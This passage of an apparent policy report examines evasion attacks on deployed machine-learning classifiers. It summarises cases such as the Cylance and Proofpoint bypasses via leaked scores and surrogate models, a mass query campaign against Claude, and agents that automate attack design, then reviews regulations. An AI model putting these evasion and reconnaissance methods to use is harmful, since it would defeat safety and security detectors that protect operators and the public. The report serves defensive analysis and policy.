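Only the phishing case closely resembles the perturbations that researchers study. It also shows the difference between a model-level and a system-level effect, since the altered logos fooled a classifier but did not get the websites past the product. In the California case, the face matcher correctly matched a man in a wig with a photograph of the same man in the same wig, and the error was accepting the forged licence.

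Some of the exercises were much closer to academic attacks. MITRE's team trained a surrogate model on public data and used it to design a printed pattern that caused a commercial face-identification service to misidentify one person as another. Kaspersky's researchers used a surrogate to attack one of their company's malware detectors, and most of the altered files evaded detection. These methods therefore work on some commercial products, although the catalogue describes no criminal using them.

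### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the labels "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized" for techniques. A technique is feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system, and realized if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident in any industry.

MITRE's labels are based on recorded use rather than difficulty. Searching journals and conference papers has only the "feasible" label, although anyone with access to a library can do it.

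### Two products that revealed too much

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed how studying a deployed classifier can lead to evasion. They read Cylance's public talks and patents, then ran its malware detector with detailed logging switched on. From the logs, they learned how the detector scored files and that a second model could override the main one. They used this to make malicious files pass as safe.

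The second exercise targeted Proofpoint's email filter, which left its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a surrogate on them. They used what they learned from the surrogate to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

Both products disclosed far more than a label, which made reconnaissance easier, as in the experiments with online prediction services. Removing scores from logs and headers takes much less work than retraining a classifier. Neither product controlled a physical system, but cars and industrial plants also keep diagnostic logs, and manufacturers could check whether these reveal a classifier's scores.

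Designers of query monitors disagree about how many accounts an attacker can obtain. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had sent its Claude models about 16 million queries through roughly 24,000 accounts, or about 670 queries per account, to train their own models on the answers. The target was a language model, and few attackers have the resources of an AI company, but the incident supports designers who assume that a determined attacker can get as many accounts as needed.

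### Who contributes to the records

The lack of cases in cars or plants partly reflects who writes the records. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for helping to expand the catalogue. Five are banks, and several sell security software or services. They include the industrial manufacturer Siemens and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, but no carmakers, water utilities or electricity utilities.

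The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025. Almost all of the 35 added since then concern language models, AI agents or the platforms that distribute models, so its growth provides little evidence about whether attacks on sign classifiers or plant detectors have become more common.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or possible harm from AI, has an entry on Tencent Keen Security Lab's study of Tesla's driver assistance. The entry reproduces the lab's account of its research, so an entry in the database is not necessarily evidence of a hostile attack. It also includes Tesla's statement that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. The statement is useful evidence about one company up to 2019, but it covers only what Tesla could observe, and a car that misread an altered sign might have recorded nothing unusual.

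In October 2026, MITRE added campaigns against American water utilities to ATT&CK, its separate catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, according to its *Updates* (2026). The announcement mentions no evasion of a classifier, though the utilities may not have had a learned anomaly detector to evade. The campaigns therefore show that hostile groups attack physical infrastructure, but not how they would respond to such a detector.

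### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the most cited argument that academic attacks differ from real ones. The gradient is the slope that standard attacks follow to find a damaging perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that there is abundant evidence of real attackers defeating AI systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial perturbations. The six researchers came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, whose research group reported the phishing incident in MITRE's catalogue.

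Research on network-security classifiers also makes this argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises the finding as a failure to identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of such attackers and gives three reasons: outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the detector is not built to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks add too little in this field to justify their drawbacks.

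These reasons are much weaker for cars than for a plant's detector. In the four-car study, perturbations computed on public detectors defeated one of the cars, and anyone can test a sign on a car they own.

Attackers' use of gradients is also hard to detect, because the victim's logs contain only the finished input. An analyst may recognise a crudely edited logo as handmade, but failing to find gradient-based attacks in the logs would be stronger evidence of their absence if someone had regularly searched for them.

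An attacker can evade a classifier without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. It treats this as the same strategy as its own gradient-based attack, but with a less efficient way of choosing candidates. McAfee's researchers also used trial and error to arrive at their strip of tape. The slogan is therefore a good reason to test products against simple tricks first, but it does not show that a classifier is safe from evasion. A defence that works only by hiding the gradient would not stop an attack like the one with tape.

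### What practitioners report

According to conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the paper on real attackers grew out of a 2022 research seminar that opened with Kathrin Grosse's talk on a survey of practitioners. Grosse's team has published two large surveys of people who work with AI in industry.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about which attacks they had encountered and which worried them. It found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it would face threats. Organisations had more defences if they had already been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This could keep the number of recorded incidents low, because an organisation that has noticed no attack may see little reason to pay for the monitoring that would reveal one.

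*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared what academic attacks assume with the access that outsiders actually have. Its anonymous survey had 271 respondents and 43 questions, and covered six kinds of attack, including evasion and model extraction. All six were possible in at least some of the systems that respondents described. Grosse and colleagues also state that earlier work had found evasion attacks outside the laboratory.

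Researchers often assumed that attackers could do more than they usually can in practice. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access at all. Many published attacks also needed more queries than Grosse and colleagues consider practical. They add that some attacks need few queries, so defences are still needed.

Data sets in industry often had fewer features than those in academic research. Fewer features give an attacker fewer inputs to manipulate, so a success rate measured on photographs may overstate the danger to a model that takes input from a few dozen sensors, though not to one that processes images from a car's camera.

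The surveys have the usual weaknesses of voluntary surveys. For the second, the researchers recruited unpaid participants through social media, online AI communities and personal contacts. Respondents worked with AI in many industries, so the results do not represent carmakers or utilities specifically. Respondents also could not report attacks that nobody noticed.

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. The 90% figure probably comes from a 2020 study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked suitable tools. That sample supports the claim that most organisations were unequipped, but it is too small to give a precise percentage, and many organisations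 may have improved since.

### From few recorded cases to low risk

These records cannot establish that the risk to physical systems is low, because an attack reaches a public record only if the victim notices that something went wrong, works out that someone deliberately fooled a classifier, and publishes the finding. If victims noticed half of all such attacks, identified the cause of a tenth of those, and published a fifth of the cases they identified, only one attack in 100 would become public. A record with no cases would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300 attacks.

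These proportions are invented, and they would vary with the type of attack. Investigators examine crashes that injure people, and they may find a sticker still on the sign. If half of such attacks became public, an empty record would be compatible with at most four such attacks. The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that altered signs have not caused many serious crashes, but it is poor evidence about quiet attacks on a plant's anomaly detector, which are designed to prevent an alarm.

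Attackers' motives are a better reason to think such attacks are rare. The successful frauds in MITRE's catalogue brought in millions of dollars, while making a stranger's car misread a sign earns the attacker nothing. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh an attack's benefits against the resources it requires. For someone who already controls a plant's network, replaying old readings may be easier than computing new ones. This argument is weaker for states and saboteurs, who benefit from the damage itself, and it could stop holding if attacks came to require fewer resources.

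*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk without waiting for incidents. A system's owner answers questions about who might attack it, how easily they could alter its inputs, and how much harm an error would do. Software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the possible attacks. The questions cover the right matters, but the published success rates are a weak point because they did not predict which attacks would work in the four-car study. For a physical product, a few tests on the actual machine would improve the estimate more than adding results from more papers.

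### Whether AI agents make reconnaissance cheaper

AI agents could make attacks easier by doing work that now takes a skilled person. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines 12 popular open-source agents that search computer systems for security flaws without human help and mainly without inside knowledge, so tools for automated reconnaissance of ordinary software are freely available.

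*Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) comes closer to studying a model itself. Its agents design attacks that determine whether a record was in a model's training data. They propose a method, test it and use the result to improve the next one. Some of their methods outperformed existing ones. The paper warns that the system could help adversaries find stronger attacks on deployed models, and suggests that the approach could extend to adversarial perturbations.

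Neither study measures whether an agent reduces the time, money or queries needed to learn how a deployed classifier labels inputs, and neither involves a physical system. A direct test would give people with and without an agent the same classifier, then compare how much of each they needed to evade it. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that agents have made reconnaissance of these classifiers easier.

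The saving would also vary by task. An agent can read manuals, train surrogates and write attack code far faster than a person, but it cannot make a car respond faster to a printed sign. Agents will therefore probably help most with attacks prepared offline on a surrogate, and query monitors cannot detect these attacks.

### What official rules require

Four official documents cover most of the systems discussed so far. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, and UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of vehicles. In December 2025, American, Australian and other security agencies jointly published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025.

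| Document | Whom it binds | What it covers on evasion | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Names adversarial examples and model evasion | No specific test; robustness must be "appropriate" |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers seeking vehicle approval where it applies | Cyber threats in general, without naming adversarial perturbations | "Appropriate and sufficient testing", with no pass mark |
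| Joint principles for operational technology | Nobody; advice for operators | Manipulation of AI models and data in general | None |
| FDA draft guidance on AI | Nobody; recommendations for manufacturers | Names model evasion as a threat | No pass mark |

Article 15 has the most explicit wording, requiring providers to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It leaves the methods of measurement to later benchmarks and standards. As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as critical infrastructure and from August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates that apply depend on the amended act.

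Two of the report's main examples fall partly or wholly outside Article 15. The act leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, so the article does not directly bind the maker of a sign classifier. The Commission must still take the AI requirements into account when it adopts new rules under that legislation. For water, gas, heating and electricity supply, the act covers AI used as a safety component, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident could qualify as high-risk, while an anomaly detector that only looks for intruders probably would not.

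UN Regulation 155 binds carmakers. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. A manufacturer must run a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test its protections before approval. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. It does not explicitly settle whether this covers a sticker on a road sign. A manufacturer could argue that the sticker is a matter of ordinary driving safety because it touches no component. The opposing argument is that the sticker attacks a vehicle function through the camera.

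The principles for operational technology advise operators to decide whether they need AI, test it, keep people responsible for safety and have a way to run the process if the AI fails. Such a fallback would limit the damage from an evasion attack whatever method the attacker used. However, the principles are voluntary and do not specify how well an anomaly detector should withstand an intruder who alters its inputs.

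Under a US law in force since 2023, a manufacturer applying to sell a medical device that has software and can connect to the internet must provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. FDA guidance recommends ways to do this, including threat analysis and penetration testing, but manufacturers can use other methods that satisfy the law. The FDA's draft guidance on AI adds deliberately altered inputs to the threats to consider but sets no minimum accuracy under attack.

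None of the four documents specifies how large a change a classifier must withstand, what the attacker knows or how often an attack may succeed. A manufacturer could therefore run a weak test, such as trying one standard attack, and describe the product as robust when the attack fails. The designers of many broken defences did this in good faith.

Designers could tailor products to a fixed numerical threshold, and a limit suited to image files would hardly apply to stickers or rewritten sensor readings. Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to state which attacks its product should withstand and have an independent team try to break it. This would cost more and produce less uniform results, but the test could change as attacks improve.

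The rules could also improve the incident records. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither rule guarantees that the public will see the reports, and an evasion attack that caused no serious harm could go unreported under the AI Act.
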